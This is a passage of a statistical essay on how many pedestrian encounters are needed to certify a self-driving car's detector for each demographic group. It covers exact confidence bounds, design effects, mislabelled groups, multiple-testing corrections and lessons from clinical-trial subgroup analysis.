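All five plans protect pedestrians equally well from a detector at the limit. The extra encounters give the developer a better chance of passing, so it would be reasonable to let developers choose and pay for a plan, provided they choose before the test begins.

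The same formula gives an upper confidence bound, called the exact or Clopper–Pearson bound, for any number of misses. The bound is the miss rate at which that many misses or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. Two misses in 6,294 encounters give a bound just under 0.1%, and three give 0.123%, so a detector with three misses fails even though its observed miss rate, 0.048%, is less than half the limit.

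Textbooks often replace this calculation with a simpler one based on the bell-shaped normal distribution. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing language models, argues against that approximation for fewer than a few hundred data points. When misses are rare, it may be inaccurate even with thousands. For 6,294 encounters, the usual formula would let a detector pass with three misses. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit would then have about a 13% chance of being approved, instead of 5%. If a test finds no misses, the formula gives an upper bound of zero for the miss rate, however short the test.

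How much testing a detector needs depends heavily on how far its failure rate is below the limit. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) used exact bounds to plan a test of a detector for objects in the road, also with a limit of 0.1%. Assuming a true failure rate of 0.05%, they needed 19,439 samples for 80% power, with up to 12 failures allowed. If the true rate were 0.08%, the test would need roughly 140,000 samples. A developer whose system barely meets the limit may find it cheaper to improve the system than to run enough tests to show that it passes.

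### Detecting a gap takes more

Much of the literature on fairness asks a different question, whether the system treats one group worse than another. Singh and colleagues give a formula for the number of people needed. For two groups of equal size it becomes

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to an alpha of 5%, split between the two directions, and a power of 80%. The terms in square brackets are the variances of a single observation in each group. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of one group and 0.2% of another. The variances add up to 0.002995 and the squared gap between the miss rates is 0.000001, so the test needs about 23,500 encounters per group, or 47,000 in all.

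This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because 0.2% is only twice 0.1%, whereas the limit in the running example is five times the detector's true rate. But the formula still gives about 14,700 people per group for telling 0.02% from 0.1%. Unlike a fixed safety limit, the other group's miss rate is an estimate with its own error.

Singh and colleagues show that using groups of equal size is slightly inefficient. The tester should sample each group in proportion to the standard deviation of its results, which is larger where misses are more common. In the example, she would take about 18,900 encounters from the group with the lower miss rate and 26,700 from the other, only 3% fewer in total than with equal groups. She also can't make up for a shortage in one group with plentiful data on the other. If the group with the 0.2% miss rate is the rare one, she still needs about 15,700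 encounters with its members, even with unlimited data on the other group.

Audits can fall far short of such numbers. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a procedure for auditing software that predicts illness. They used simulated patients, 12,000 in each generated set, so that they knew in advance which disparities were real. Dividing the patients by 15 traits and three combinations of traits produced 78 groups. The median group had 308 patients in the test data, the smallest (Black and uninsured) had 30, and none had the 8,000 that Roy and colleagues said were needed.

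The paper's own simulation doesn't fully support its figure of 8,000 patients per group. That figure is meant to give 80% power to detect a gap of 5 percentage points in "equalized odds", which is the larger of two differences between groups, one in how often the software recognises sick patients and the other in how often it raises a false alarm about healthy ones. But the simulation gives 73% power at 8,000 and 88% at 12,000, which puts the 80% mark closer to 9,500. The same table lists 4.6 points as the smallest detectable gap with 1,000 patients per group, yet at that size it gives only a 15% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points.

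The figures would differ less if some count all patients and others count only sick ones. Healthy patients provide no information about how many sick patients the software misses. By the formula above, detecting a 5-point gap around a rate of 30% requires about 1,300 sick patients per group. If 17% of patients have the disease, the lowest share in the simulation, that means about 7,800 patients per group. Roy and colleagues conclude that an auditor should calculate the smallest detectable gap for each trait from the number of sick patients in its smallest group, rather than rely on a single required size. For age, they observed an 11-point gap that was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, but the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more.

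A test of pedestrian encounters avoids this complication because every encounter includes a person the detector might miss. But a group of 308 would still be much too small. Even if the detector missed none of them, the upper confidence bound would be 0.97%, almost ten times the limit.

### Many frames of few people

Every calculation so far assumes that encounters are independent. Frames from the same approach are not, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge in their own analysis. Medical and educational researchers face the same difficulty when they study patients from one clinic or pupils from one class. They correct for it with a number called the design effect:

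design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations per person, and ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's observations are. It is 0 if two observations of the same person are no more alike than observations of two different people, and 1 if a person's observations are always the same. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would provide as much information.

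*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 600 observations, 20 from each subject, and ρ of 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.6 = 12.4, so the 600 observations provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. Values of ρ vary widely. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most of them between 0 and 0.2. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a set of questions about maintaining industrial machines, contains about 45 variants of each underlying problem, and ρ averaged 0.9 across the 30 AI models tested. Its several thousand questions provided only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and accounting for this raised a margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

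Suppose a tester films 100 wheelchair users and keeps 60 frames of each, for a total of 6,000 frames, close to the 6,294 in the two-miss plan. If ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 36.4, so her frames provide about as much information as 165 independent observations. If the detector makes no mistakes, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1.8%. Counting the frames as independent would give 0.05%, and the detector would pass without enough evidence.

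Counting encounters instead of frames removes most of this problem, but the same person may still appear in many encounters. The cheapest way to collect 6,300 encounters with wheelchair users would be to hire 20 volunteers and drive towards each of them 315 times on a test track. Even a small ρ of 0.05 would then produce a design effect of 16.7 and an effective sample of 377. If each person appears in only ten encounters, the design effect falls to 1.45, and she needs about 9,100 encounters with some 910 people. If the detector always recognises some wheelchairs and never recognises others, ρ is 1. Repeated encounters with the same person then add no information, so she needs 6,294 different people.

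The tester will rarely know ρ beforehand, and a handful of misses is too few to estimate it. *Model validation in machine learning* therefore recommends treating the number of independent subjects as the main measure of sample size. By that standard, even the bounds for the children in Li and colleagues' study are optimistic, because the 591 are labelled boxes and several boxes may show the same child.

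### The cost of a rare group

A tester who collects encounters by driving around meets each group only as often as it appears on the street. If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the pedestrians a car meets, she must record about 1.26 million encounters to get 6,294 with wheelchair users. With 100 cars each recording ten encounters a day, this would take almost three and a half years. The developer would probably have updated the software many times by then, so the early encounters would come from an outdated version of the detector.

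Children made up 2.9% of the people whose age Li and colleagues labelled. At that share, the tester would need about 214,000 encounters to include enough children, which is feasible for a company with a large fleet. This approach soon becomes impossible for combinations of traits. If 3% of wheelchair users on the street were children, the tester would need 42 million encounters to test that group alone.

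She can save time by driving where members of the group are common, for example near a rehabilitation hospital. The formulas allow this because they require a certain number of people from each group, not a random sample of all pedestrians. But the street outside a hospital may have slow traffic and good lighting, and a low miss rate there would not show that the detector works on a fast road at night. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a similar idea, choosing test routes that produce more of the events of interest and then correcting the results statistically. They found no study that used this approach to justify a specific reduction in road testing.

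### Mistakes about who belongs to the group

Someone must also identify the 6,294 wheelchair users among 1.26 million pedestrians. Singh and colleagues leave errors in group labels to future work, but such errors can invalidate the calculation when the group is rare.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) studied audits of insurance prices in which the auditor has to guess customers' race from their names and addresses. Wrong guesses put some people in the wrong group, so the result for each guessed group is a weighted average over people from several actual groups. This tends to pull the minority's results towards the majority's, even when most guesses are correct. Their argument applies to any trait that an auditor has to guess.

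Suppose a program that labels pedestrians automatically recognises 95% of wheelchair users and wrongly reports a wheelchair for 1% of everyone else. Among a million pedestrians, 5,000 of them wheelchair users, it puts 4,750 wheelchair users and 9,950 other people in its "wheelchair" group. The program is right about 99% of the time, yet two-thirds of the people in that group don't use a wheelchair. If the detector misses 0.1% of wheelchair users and 0.02% of others, the detector's miss rate in the group is 0.046%. The two-miss plan, which should approve a detector at the limit no more than 5% of the time, would approve this one 45% of the time if it were tested on that group.

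Human annotators do better, but their labels are also less reliable for rare groups. Li and colleagues measured how well their two annotators agreed about age using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the night-time images it was 0.85, which researchers conventionally describe as almost perfect. If both annotators counted about the same number of children, that score implies they disagreed about some 20 people, in a set with a final count of 68 children. A different arbitrator might have settled those cases differently.

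Checking all 14,700 people whom the program labels as wheelchair users would take modest effort and would remove those labelled wrongly. It would not recover the wheelchair users whom the program fails to label, who may matter most. Xin and colleagues found that errors in guessing race were related to the insurance prices under study, so measured disparities could be too small or too large. Similarly, the errors of a labelling program that uses the car's own images could easily be related to the detector's misses, because a wheelchair that is hard for the detector to identify is probably hard for the program too. If the program fails to label half of the wheelchair users whom the detector misses, but correctly labels nearly all the others, the measured miss rate will be about half the true one. The tester therefore needs labels that do not depend on what the detector can identify. She could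 recruit volunteers who describe themselves, or have annotators watch each approach until the person is close enough to see clearly.

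## Does testing many groups call for a correction?

Statisticians often make each test stricter when there are many groups, because each test is another chance to make a mistake. Whether a tester needs this correction depends on what she wants to claim. If she will certify the detector only when all twenty groups pass, she can test each group at the full 5% level. If she wants to publish a list of whichever groups passed, or to accuse the developer of failing some group, she needs the correction because errors accumulate across the tests.

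### One certificate for all groups

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the detector is unsafe for at least one group, say children. The tester issues the certificate only if every group passes, so she can't issue it unless children pass. Therefore

P(all twenty groups pass) ≤ P(children pass) ≤ 5%

The first step holds because all twenty can pass only if children pass. The second holds because she designed the children's test that way. The argument works for any unsafe group and any number of them, even if the results for different groups are related.

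Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The detector is unacceptable if it is unsafe for any group (a union), and acceptable only if it is safe for every group (an intersection). Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, set out the general theory, with upholstery fabric as the example. The fabric had to meet nine standards, including strength, colourfastness and flammability, and a buyer wanted to keep the risk of accepting fabric that failed any of them below a small, fixed level. Tests of equivalence rest on the same reasoning. Dobson and Murphy (2022), in *Controlling the Alpha Risk of Multiple Equivalence Tests*, describe a comparison of two laboratories whose average results may differ by no more than a set margin. The statistician tests separately that the difference is not too high and that it is not too low, each time at the full alpha.

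Berger also showed that the 5% bound can't be lowered in general. The risk reaches 5% when the detector's miss rate is at the limit for one group and nearly zero for the rest. In less extreme cases the risk is far lower. Suppose the tester uses the plan that allows two misses in 6,294 encounters, and the detector's miss rate is 0.1% in one group and 0.02% in the other nineteen. She will certify it only 0.3% of the time, mostly because the detector will fail the test by bad luck in some of the other nineteen groups.

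That loss of power doesn't justify relaxing the individual tests. The same issue arises in drug trials with "co-primary endpoints", which are outcomes that must all improve before regulators accept that a drug works. For example, a migraine drug may have to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, confirms that such trials need no correction for multiplicity. It also rejects suggestions to test each outcome at 6% or 7% to make up for lost power, because that would weaken the evidence on each one. The same objection applies to pedestrian detection. If each group were tested at 7%, a detector that is at the limit for children and excellent for everyone else could have a 7% chance of approval.

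The same reasoning applies to the optimist's and pessimist's tests, which Himmelreich and colleagues present "ignoring multiple testing". The pessimist presumes that some group is badly served and requires every group to pass, so this is an intersection-union test and needs no correction. The omission does matter for the optimist's test, which rejects the system if any one group fails badly enough.

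### The price is power

A good detector that must pass all twenty tests can fail any of them by chance. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, the detector passes all twenty with probability 0.8^20, or 1.2%. The FDA gives the example of requiring success on two outcomes, where 80% power for each gives 64% power for both. It advises drug companies to think carefully before requiring more than two.

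To have an 80% chance of passing all twenty groups, the detector needs a 98.9% chance of passing each one (0.8^(1/20)). In the running example, that requires about 11,840 encounters per group, with at most six misses allowed in each.

| Misses allowed per group | Encounters per group | One group passes | All twenty pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% | 0.0006% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 87% | 6% |
| 4 | 9,151 | 96% | 45% |
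| 6 | 11,840 | 98.9% | 80% |

The full test takes about 237,000 encounters. That is almost twice as many per group as a single group tested alone would need for 87% power. The tester doesn't need a standard correction. If she applied one, she would have to collect more than 21,000 encounters per group for the same chance of passing.

These figures assume that the detector works equally well for everyone, which the studies of children make doubtful. Suppose its miss rate is 0.05% for children, half the limit, and 0.02% for the other nineteen groups. The detector then passes the six-miss plan for children only 62% of the time, and its chance of earning a certificate falls from 80% to 50%. The samples don't have to be the same size for every group, so a developer who expects the detector to do worse for one group should run a longer test for that group and fix its length in advance.

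### Listing the groups that passed

Suppose nineteen groups pass and wheelchair users fail. Under the rule above, the tester can claim nothing, even about the nineteen. The developer will want a label that lists the nineteen, but the proof does not cover such a label, because an unsafe group could then be listed even if another group failed.

In the worst case, the detector is exactly at the limit for all twenty groups. Each group then has a 5% chance of being wrongly approved, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is wrongly approved is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Statisticians call the probability of at least one such error the familywise error rate.

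The Bonferroni method brings this rate down to 5% by dividing alpha by the number of groups, so that each of twenty tests uses 0.25%. Twenty risks of 0.25% can't add up to more than 5%, however the results are related. The zero-miss plan then needs 5,989 encounters instead of 2,995. The correction also roughly doubles the number of encounters needed for a plan with reasonable power. With about 13,550 encounters and four misses allowed, the detector in the running example has an 86% chance of passing in a given group, compared with 87% for 6,294 encounters without the correction.

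The shares of alpha need not be equal. The FDA's guidance allows weights if the company fixes them in advance, which could help with rare groups. If the tester gives wheelchair users 3% and divides the remaining 2% equally among the other nineteen groups, the zero-miss plan for wheelchair users falls from 5,989 encounters to 3,505, while the plan for each other group rises to 6,854. This is worthwhile because encounters with wheelchair users are so much harder to collect.

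Holm's method gives the same protection as equal Bonferroni shares and never approves fewer groups. It uses each group's p-value, which here is the probability that a detector exactly at the limit would do at least as well as this one did. The tester starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with alpha divided by the number of groups. If the p-value is no larger, the group passes, and she compares the next smallest with alpha divided by the number of groups left. She stops at the first group that fails. Suppose she tests four groups with 6,294 encounters each.

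| Group | Misses | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.18% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| B | 1 | 1.34% | 1.25% | 1.67% |
| C | 1 | 1.34% | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| D | 2 | 4.99% | 1.25% | 5% |

Bonferroni approves only group A, while Holm approves all four. The thresholds can safely rise because every unsafe group is still on the tester's list when she makes her first mistake. If three groups are unsafe, the threshold at that point is at most a third of alpha. With alpha at 5%, each of the three has at most a third of a 5% chance of being that first mistake, so the chance of making any mistake is at most 5%.

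Now suppose that every group has two misses. All four p-values are 4.99%, so the all-or-nothing certificate covers every group, but Holm's method stops at the first step and approves none. The certificate can approve all four groups on the same data because a tester who uses it gives up the right to claim anything if a single group fails. She has to choose between the two methods before she sees the results.

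Hochberg's method, which the FDA also describes, largely removes this dilemma. It uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. If that is below 5%, the tester approves every group, exactly as in the intersection-union test. If not, she compares the second largest with 2.5%, the third largest with 1.67%, and so on, until one falls below its threshold. She then approves that group and all those with smaller p-values. She can therefore try for the full certificate and, if that fails, may still be able to approve some of the groups.

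Unlike Holm's method, Hochberg's requires an assumption about how the tests are correlated. It is valid if they are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation, but it can fail when they are negatively correlated. Tests on groups that share no members should be independent, so Hochberg's method looks like the best choice for twenty such groups.

A developer might still publish raw results for groups outside the plan. The FDA allows drug labels to include such descriptive results, but not in a way that implies a rigorous conclusion. A car's label could follow the same rule.

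### Flagging groups for a closer look

When auditors search for unfair treatment, testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tests twenty groups for a gap at an alpha of 5%, and the system treats everyone alike, she will raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Comparing every group with every other increases the risk further, because twenty groups form 190 pairs. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, instead compares each group with people who differ from it on every trait that defines it, and then applies Holm's method.

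A guarantee against even one false alarm may be too strict for an audit. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying one. For flags, they use a weaker standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. At a rate of 10%, an auditor who flags thirty groups should expect about three of the flags to be wrong.

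The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold equal to its rank times alpha, divided by the number of groups. She finds the largest p-value that is no larger than its threshold, then flags that group and every group ranked before it. With twenty groups and an alpha of 10%, the thresholds are 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2% and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.2%, 0.8%, 1.3% and 1.8%, and the rest are above 10%, she flags four groups. Bonferroni and Holm would flag only one at the same alpha.

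Cherian and Candès applied this to COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They looked for groups that the software wrongly labelled high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average. Earlier work had concentrated on race, but their method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

The method would be a poor basis for a safety label. At a rate of 5%, a list of twenty approved groups could be expected to include one unsafe group, and the correct approval of the other nineteen would not protect the people in it.

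Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, separate formal accusations from early warnings. An auditor who formally declares a violation needs strong protection against false declarations. One who is looking for early signs of trouble should accept more false alarms in order to miss less. (Tang and colleagues call the formal declaration "violation certification", so in their paper a certificate is bad news for the developer.)

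There is a good case for not correcting early warnings about a safety limit. Suppose the auditor has 3,000 encounters per group and flags a group when the number of misses would be surprising for a detector at the limit. At an alpha of 5%, she flags a group with seven or more misses and catches a group whose true miss rate is 0.3% about 79% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for twenty groups, she needs ten misses and catches that group only 41% of the time. The correction prevents very few false alarms in this case, because a safe detector's miss rate should be well below the limit. Even with the seven-miss threshold, a detector with a miss rate of 0.02% in all twenty groups would produce a false alarm less than once in 10,000 audits. The 64% figure applies to tests for gaps, where a perfectly fair system is exactly on the boundary between the two hypotheses.

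### Failures that hide in combinations

A detector can be safe for each of the twenty groups and still be unsafe for people who belong to two of them. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit a party. They imagine software that accepts black men and white women and refuses everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, the software accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so testing by race and then by sex would not reveal the problem.

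Among pedestrians, the more likely danger is a rare combination of traits. Suppose 3% of wheelchair users are children. If the detector misses 2% of those children, twenty times the limit, but only 0.02% of adult wheelchair users, the miss rate for all wheelchair users is 0.079%, which is below the limit. Children in wheelchairs are an even smaller share of all children, so they barely affect that group's rate, and both groups can properly pass.

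Kearns and colleagues propose checking every group that a simple rule can define from the protected traits. They can't check every conceivable group, because the people a system misses are themselves a group, with a miss rate of 100%. Their check weights each group's disparity by its share of the population, so it could easily overlook children in wheelchairs. If wheelchair users are 0.5% of pedestrians, these children are 0.015%, and a tester would have to set the tolerance for this weighted disparity below about 0.00015 to notice a detector that missed all of them.

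They also prove that, in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the most badly treated group, though standard machine-learning methods often find it in practice. This problem arises when there are too many traits for a computer to check every combination. In a pedestrian test, a computer can easily check them all, but it is hard to get enough data.

### What a thousand groups would cost

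A tester might define groups by five traits with three levels each, such as three age bands and three ranges of skin tone. For each trait, the tester either picks one level or ignores the trait, which gives four options. Five traits give 4^5, or 1,024, combinations. Excluding the one in which every trait is ignored, which includes everybody, leaves 1,023 groups.

A Bonferroni correction for 1,023 groups reduces alpha to about 0.005% per group. This increases the zero-miss plan only from 2,995 encounters to about 9,900, because the number of encounters depends on the logarithm of alpha. The plan requires about 10,850 encounters for the 2,592 groups that Himmelreich and colleagues count from six traits in a European setting, and 16,800 for a million groups.

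The main difficulty is finding the people. Suppose the rarest level of each of five traits describes 5% of pedestrians, and the traits are independent. Then one pedestrian in 3.2 million has the rarest level of all five. Without a correction, the test requires 2,995 such people, and a tester who collects encounters by driving around would need 9.6 billion encounters to meet that many. With the correction, the tester would need nearly 32 billion. Neither is possible, so dropping the correction would not make the test feasible.

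An all-or-nothing certificate requires testing only 243 of the 1,023 groups, those that specify all five traits. Every other group combines some of these, and its miss rate is an average of their rates. If the miss rate is below the limit in all 243, it must therefore be below the limit in the other 780. Passing all 243 tests also rules out gerrymandering on these five traits. For an 80% chance of passing them all, the running example needs about 17,000 encounters in each group, or about 4.1 million in total, with at most ten misses per group.

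### Allowing for overlap

When a label covers overlapping groups, Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be. "Women" and "women over 65" share members, so errors in their results tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of making at least one error. *Family-wise error rate control in clinical trials with overlapping populations* (2025) makes this point about drug trials.

Wang (2026), in *ATHOS*, measured how much smaller the correction can be when groups overlap. A trial of HIV drugs had 221 groups made from eleven traits and their pairwise combinations. Because the groups shared patients, they needed about the same correction as 100 independent tests. If the same held for pedestrians, correcting for 100 groups instead of 221 would reduce the zero-miss plan from about 8,400 encounters to 7,600. In two comparisons from the HIV trial, Wang's method confirmed a benefit in 188 and 73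 groups, compared with 179 and 62 for Holm's method.

Those gains are modest, and estimating the overlap wrongly can lead to many false claims. The bootstrap, a common tool, uses variation within the collected data to estimate how much results would vary if researchers repeated the study. In simulated trials with 200 patients, 1,497 groups and a treatment that did nothing, Wang found that a bootstrap method produced false claims 40% of the time, although its nominal limit was 2.5%. Wang's own procedure confirms a group only if the bootstrap agrees with a second method, which randomly reassigns patients between treatment and control to see what chance alone would produce. Together, the two methods produced false claims in 2.6% of trials. Researchers can't apply the second method directly to a test of a single detector, because such a test has no treatment and control.

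Overlap between groups causes less difficulty for flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg method works for groups that don't overlap. Cherian and Candès extend the proof to overlapping groups when each result has only two possible values, such as miss or detection. Both proofs are for large samples and assume that no group's share of the population is close to zero.

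### Guarantees for many groups at once

Cherian and Candès also offer a confidence bound for every group in a large collection, with all the bounds valid at once, which is more flexible than a list of passes and failures. The auditor draws a new data set at random from her test data, allowing repeats, and records how far each group's result moves. She keeps only the largest movement in any group, after adjusting for group size, and repeats this hundreds of times. The 95th percentile of these largest movements sets the margin of error for every group. Because the margin allows for the worst group, the auditor can choose any group in the collection after seeing the results and quote its bound without further correction. The collection can even be infinite, such as all possible age ranges.

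The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In one of their simulations, the bounds should all have held together in 90% of trials, but did so in 81% with 200 observations and 88% with 1,600. The margins also widen quickly as groups get smaller. In their main examples, once a group is below 1% of the data, halving its share makes the margin four times as wide, whereas halving a sample ordinarily widens a margin by about 40%. Wheelchair users, at 0.5% of pedestrians, would be below that 1% threshold.

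Rare failures cause a further problem for any bootstrap. If the detector found all 3,000 people in a group, every resample of those 3,000 encounters will also contain no misses, so resampling that group alone would give an estimated miss rate of exactly zero with a margin of zero. Cherian and Candès recommend scaling the margins by the variability of the whole data set, which avoids this but makes a small group's bound depend on how the detector performed on other people. When the tester has a fixed list of groups, exact binomial bounds with a Bonferroni correction seem safer because they hold for samples of any size.

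*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, a different kind of guarantee for software that predicts probabilities, such as the chance that someone will repay a loan. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the people given an 80% chance of repaying do repay. Multicalibration requires this to hold approximately within every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups. The paper's algorithm looks for a group whose predictions are miscalibrated, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more.

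Accurate probabilities don't guarantee a low miss rate. An example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues helps show why. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but someone who takes an umbrella only when rain is more likely than not will have one on every wet day in A and on neither wet day in B. Similarly, a detector could give wheelchair users low confidence scores that are accurate, and miss them all because the scores are below its threshold. If it draws no box around a person, there is no score to calibrate.

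Multicalibration also covers only groups above a minimum share of the population. In the simplest version of the analysis by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the data required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, much as it does under Bonferroni, but also with the sixth power of one divided by the minimum share. Halving that share multiplies the data required by 64, though they go on to reduce this requirement.

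When a group is tiny, no method of combining tests can make up for having so few people to test. If a test includes 30 members of a group and the detector finds them all, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 9.5% when that is the only group tested. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,023 groups, the bound is 28%. Both are so far above 0.1% that the choice of correction makes no practical difference.

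## Which rules from clinical trials carry over?

Medical researchers have argued about small groups for decades, and regulators have turned much of that argument into written rules. A tester of pedestrian detectors can adopt most of the procedures in these rules, such as naming the groups in advance and keeping the test data sealed. Drug companies usually show that a treatment works on average, and regulators then presume that it works for every group unless they see evidence against this. The tester can't presume the same of a detector, because a safety limit for each group requires evidence from each group.

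### Aspirin and the star signs

The best-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988 that enrolled 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) reports that 804 of the 8,587 patients assigned to aspirin (9.4%) died within a month, compared with 1,016 of the other 8,600 (11.8%). Chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a million trials. The investigators then divided the patients by star sign, picked out the signs with the least promising results and combined them. Aspirin appeared useless for patients born under Libra or Gemini, of whom 150 died with it and 147 without it, but it appeared to halve the death rate among Capricorns.

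Such results are to be expected. Each star sign had about 1,430 patients. Even if aspirin works equally well for everyone, it will look useless or harmful in about 7% of groups that small, and the chance of this happening for at least one of the twelve signs is about 56%.

The choice of outcome creates more chances for error. *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a set of tables from EBCTCG, a group that pools breast cancer trials, includes ISIS-1, an earlier heart-attack trial of the drug atenolol. When the investigators counted deaths up to the day after treatment began, atenolol seemed to work best for patients born under Leo. When they counted deaths over the first week, only those born under Scorpio showed a significant benefit.

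In 1978 a trial of 585 patients, only 179 of them women, suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke". According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the FDA therefore approved aspirin for this use only in men, and did not include women until 1998. Distrust of subgroup findings can thus protect the smaller group from losing a treatment that works.

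### What trials do about it

The first precaution is a written plan. *WATCH* (Sechidis, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a procedure for drug companies, recommends finishing the plan before "database lock", after which nobody may change the trial's data. For each trait, the company records how strong the outside evidence is that the drug will work differently in people with that trait. If the evidence is moderate or strong, the company also records which group is expected to benefit more.

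ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics, treats most subgroup analyses as exploratory, meaning that they suggest ideas for later trials to check. A subgroup analysis is confirmatory only if the company builds it into the trial's main plan, with enough patients and a correction for multiple testing if needed.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) asks companies to separate "key" subgroups, where there is some reason to expect a different effect, from those they examine only for completeness. Listing a group for later analysis doesn't make it a key one. If there is a strong reason to expect very different effects, the company should usually run separate trials. Peto, who is stricter, would give somewhat more weight to a single planned comparison with a predicted direction, but warns that planning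 several can still produce seriously wrong answers.

Researchers should also test the difference between groups directly. EBCTCG describes an invented trial in which a treatment seems to work only for women born on odd dates. Each figure in the table is the number of deaths among 500 women.

| Date of birth | Treated | Untreated | Reduction in death rate | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
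| Odd | 22 | 38 | 3.2 points | Yes |
| Even | 18 | 22 | 0.8 points | No |

An interaction test checks whether the two reductions differ by more than chance would explain. Here they differ by 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9 points. If the treatment worked equally well for both groups, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 22% of the time, so these results don't show that it works for one group and not for the other.

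Interaction tests miss many real differences. If a trial estimates the average effect with variance V, each half of the patients gives an estimate with variance 2V, so the difference between the halves has variance 4V. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many patients as detecting the average effect, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

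The interaction test also doesn't protect researchers who choose the groups after seeing the results. SHEU's *Astrology, aspirin and your heart* quotes the ISIS-2 report, in which aspirin appeared to increase deaths by 9% among patients born under Gemini and Libra and to reduce them by 28% among patients born under the other signs. An interaction test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.2%. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, so the chance that some pair would stand out this much could be as high as 13%.

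The European Medicines Agency therefore treats an interaction test as a warning. It recommends a significance level above 5% and no correction for the number of groups, for much the same reason that an auditor should not apply that correction to early warnings about a safety limit. The agency judges whether a difference is credible mainly by whether it has a plausible biological explanation and appears again in other trials.

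Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, turned such judgements into a questionnaire called ICEMAN. For a single trial it has five questions:

1. Did the researchers correctly predict which group would benefit more?
2. Does earlier evidence support the difference?
3. Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
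4. Did the researchers test only a few traits, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the trait is a quantity such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-off points?

The user then rates the claim's credibility as very low, low, moderate or high, which corresponds roughly to a probability of under 25%, 25–50%, 51–75% or over 75% that the difference is real. These ranges are judgements, and Schandelmaier and colleagues doubt that there will ever be enough replication attempts to check them.

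A tester could ask similar questions about the findings on pedestrian detection. The finding that detectors miss children more often than adults would rate well, since it appeared in different photographs with different detectors, and children's small size is a plausible reason. The finding that detectors miss women more often than men at night would rate lower, because it rests mainly on one set of images and nobody has explained it convincingly. These ratings could help the tester decide what to investigate first. But Schandelmaier and colleagues designed ICEMAN only for claims that a difference exists, and note that claims of no difference need other criteria, so a low rating for the finding about women is not evidence that detectors find women and men equally well.

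### How often researchers follow the rules

*Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2012) examined 64 trials published in 2007 whose investigators claimed that a treatment's main effect differed between groups. The investigators had clearly planned the comparison in advance in 26 trials (41%) and correctly predicted its direction in four (6%). Only six trials (9%) reported a significant interaction test.

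Trial reports are an unreliable guide to which subgroup analyses were planned in advance. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* summarises a 2014 study by Kasenda and colleagues of 515 trials. In 132 trials, the investigators reported subgroup analyses that were missing from their protocols, and in 64 they left out planned ones. The protocols did not support about a third of the investigators' statements that they had planned an analysis in advance.

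Practice has not improved much since, at least in studies that pool patients' records from several trials. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, found 336 protocols that planned such comparisons, of which 12 predicted a direction. They could compare 166 protocols with the published reports, and in only 32 cases did the two fully match. In 95 cases, or 57%, the researchers had dropped at least one planned analysis. (The abstract gives 77%, but that is a share of the mismatched cases only.)

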